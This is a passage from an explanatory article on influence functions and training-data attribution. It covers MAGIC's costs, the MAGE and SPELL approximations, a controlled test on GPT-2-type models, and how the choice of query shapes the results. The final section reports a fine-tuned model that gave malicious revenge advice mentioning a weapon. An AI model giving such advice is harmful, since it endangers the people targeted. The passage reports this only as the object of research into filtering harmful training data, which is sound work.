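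Researchers can often find a smooth variant of a training procedure, though this may take some work. A simpler solution is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The method then doesn't measure the influence of data during those steps.

The scores also leave out the usual variation between training runs, because tests of this kind fix the randomness. A removed example keeps its place in the data order with a weight of zero, whereas deleting it and retraining with a new random order would add that variation to the result. A user can estimate the average effect with MAGIC by repeating the calculation for several random seeds, but each repetition takes more compute.

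MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took about 15 minutes on a single processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But most of the computation in TRAK and EK-FAC is shared across queries. MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, so it needs more than the other two when there are many.

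Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by combining queries, since a single pass can calculate any weighted sum of the queries' influence vectors. After B passes, they estimate each query's vector by its projection onto the span of the B results, which takes one additional forward calculation per pass. By their approximation, the score is proportional to the length of the projected vector. If the span contains a quarter of a vector's squared length, the score is therefore about half of MAGIC's.

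They propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE chooses them to reproduce the matrix as a whole, so it concentrates on queries with large influences. SPELL gives every query equal importance, as the LDS does. The table gives average scores for 500 queries with 1 per cent of the data removed.

| Method | Passes | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Small language model, children's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
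| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the passes therefore loses about half of the score. The choice of measure also makes a large difference. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE's estimate of the whole matrix had a relative error of only 16 per cent, but its LDS was 0.34. Accuracy is lost because 100 measurements can't reproduce 500 different rows, which is another kind of span limit. Randomness can't explain the loss, because MAGIC predicted the same retrained models well.

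Removing 5 per cent of the data lowered MAGIC's score on CIFAR-10 from 0.91 to 0.78 but left it unchanged on the language model. The CIFAR-10 model, a ResNet, was trained from scratch on its full data set, while the language model was only fine-tuned from a pretrained checkpoint. This fits the idea that short training runs from a good starting point are closer to linear in the data weights, but the two tasks also used different data and optimisers.

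### A controlled test on language models

Tracing what a language model learned in pretraining usually involves many queries and a huge data set, so Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) left methods like MAGIC out of *Under the Influence*. They also checked whether the highest-scoring training sentences contain the property the model needed to learn, which is different from what the LDS measures.

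The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, they also trained a model on the same data without the sentences containing that property. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so there was good reason to think the removed sentences mattered. For example, removing sentences with words such as "anymore" in their proper negative context lowered the largest model's accuracy on such words from 86 to 54 per cent.

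The test covered four grammatical patterns and a set of facts about the world. It compared K-FAC and TrackStar, which both correct for curvature, with GradSim, which compares compressed gradients directly. For each query, the researchers ranked sentences by how much more they supported the correct version (e.g. "The boy hurt himself") than the incorrect one ("The boy hurt herself"), and counted how many of the top ten contained the property.

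For the largest model, the best method reached these shares:

| Property | Top-ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few …" and similar phrases | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative context | up to 51% |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

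K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was weakest throughout. Curvature therefore seems to matter, although the methods also differ in other ways. For BM25, a standard search method based on matching words, the top ten sentences all contained reflexives. It equalled the best influence method on word order but did worse on the other properties.

Many of the other sentences were relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". A low share may therefore mean that the estimate is wrong, or that the model learned from indirect evidence. Distinguishing these explanations requires removing the sentences and retraining the model. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Dai and colleagues that did this for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing influential sentences without the target pattern reduced accuracy more than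 removing the same number of random sentences.

The results for facts are the hardest to interpret. On Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. Of the same sentences, 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name and a date. These fragments are a problem with the score, not with the span or the training. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute them to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

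Randomness may also have affected which facts entered the test. The full Wikipedia model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but its overall accuracy on 3,221 facts was only 3.2 percentage points higher, so the filtered model must have got roughly 160 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. But each model was trained only once, with its own data order, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

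All three methods also used gradients from the finished model. A sentence that mattered early in training could score low because the gradients later changed, and the experiment didn't record when the model saw each sentence. Changes in the gradients and the span limit are both possible causes of the missed sentences.

### Choosing what to ask about

An influence estimate depends on the query's gradient as well as the training data. In the running example, the test gradient (1, 2, 5) gives x₁ and x₂ weights of −1 and 2. For a query with gradient (1, 0, 0), the weights would be 1 and 0, so x₂ would appear irrelevant. An accurate curvature estimate doesn't help if the query doesn't represent the behaviour being explained.

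Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how this happens in language models. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of normal and harmful opinions, then asked it how to take revenge. Its answer described a weapon but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. When they used the loss on this answer as the query, influence functions identified training data about legal terms, tax relief and food as influential. The query included every word of the answer, and most of them had little to do with the malice.

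Their alternative uses a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as "evil". The query becomes the strength of the activations along that direction, and the rest of the influence formula stays the same. For the revenge question, the highest-ranked data was now about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The rankings were tested by retraining on four data sets, each half normal and half harmful. Another language model judged how evil the resulting models were. Removing the highest-ranked data made the models less evil, and training on that data alone usually made them more so. For the data set containing insecure computer code, training on all of it gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a selected part gave a score about ten times as high. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four data sets. Both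 methods used the same EK-FAC approximation of curvature, so the difference comes from the query.

The advantage was less clear on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations for training assistants. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when Kowal and colleagues kept only a very small share of the data, and better when they kept more than 10 per cent. The best method overall used no gradients. It scored each conversation by how strongly the model's activations pointed in the "evil" direction, and ran about 20 times as fast. Compared with training on all the conversations, training on the 5 per cent that it rated safest lowered the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8 and left the instruction-following score at 67 per cent. A method can find harmful examples just by recognising what they contain, so success at filtering data is weak evidence that it predicts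 retraining.
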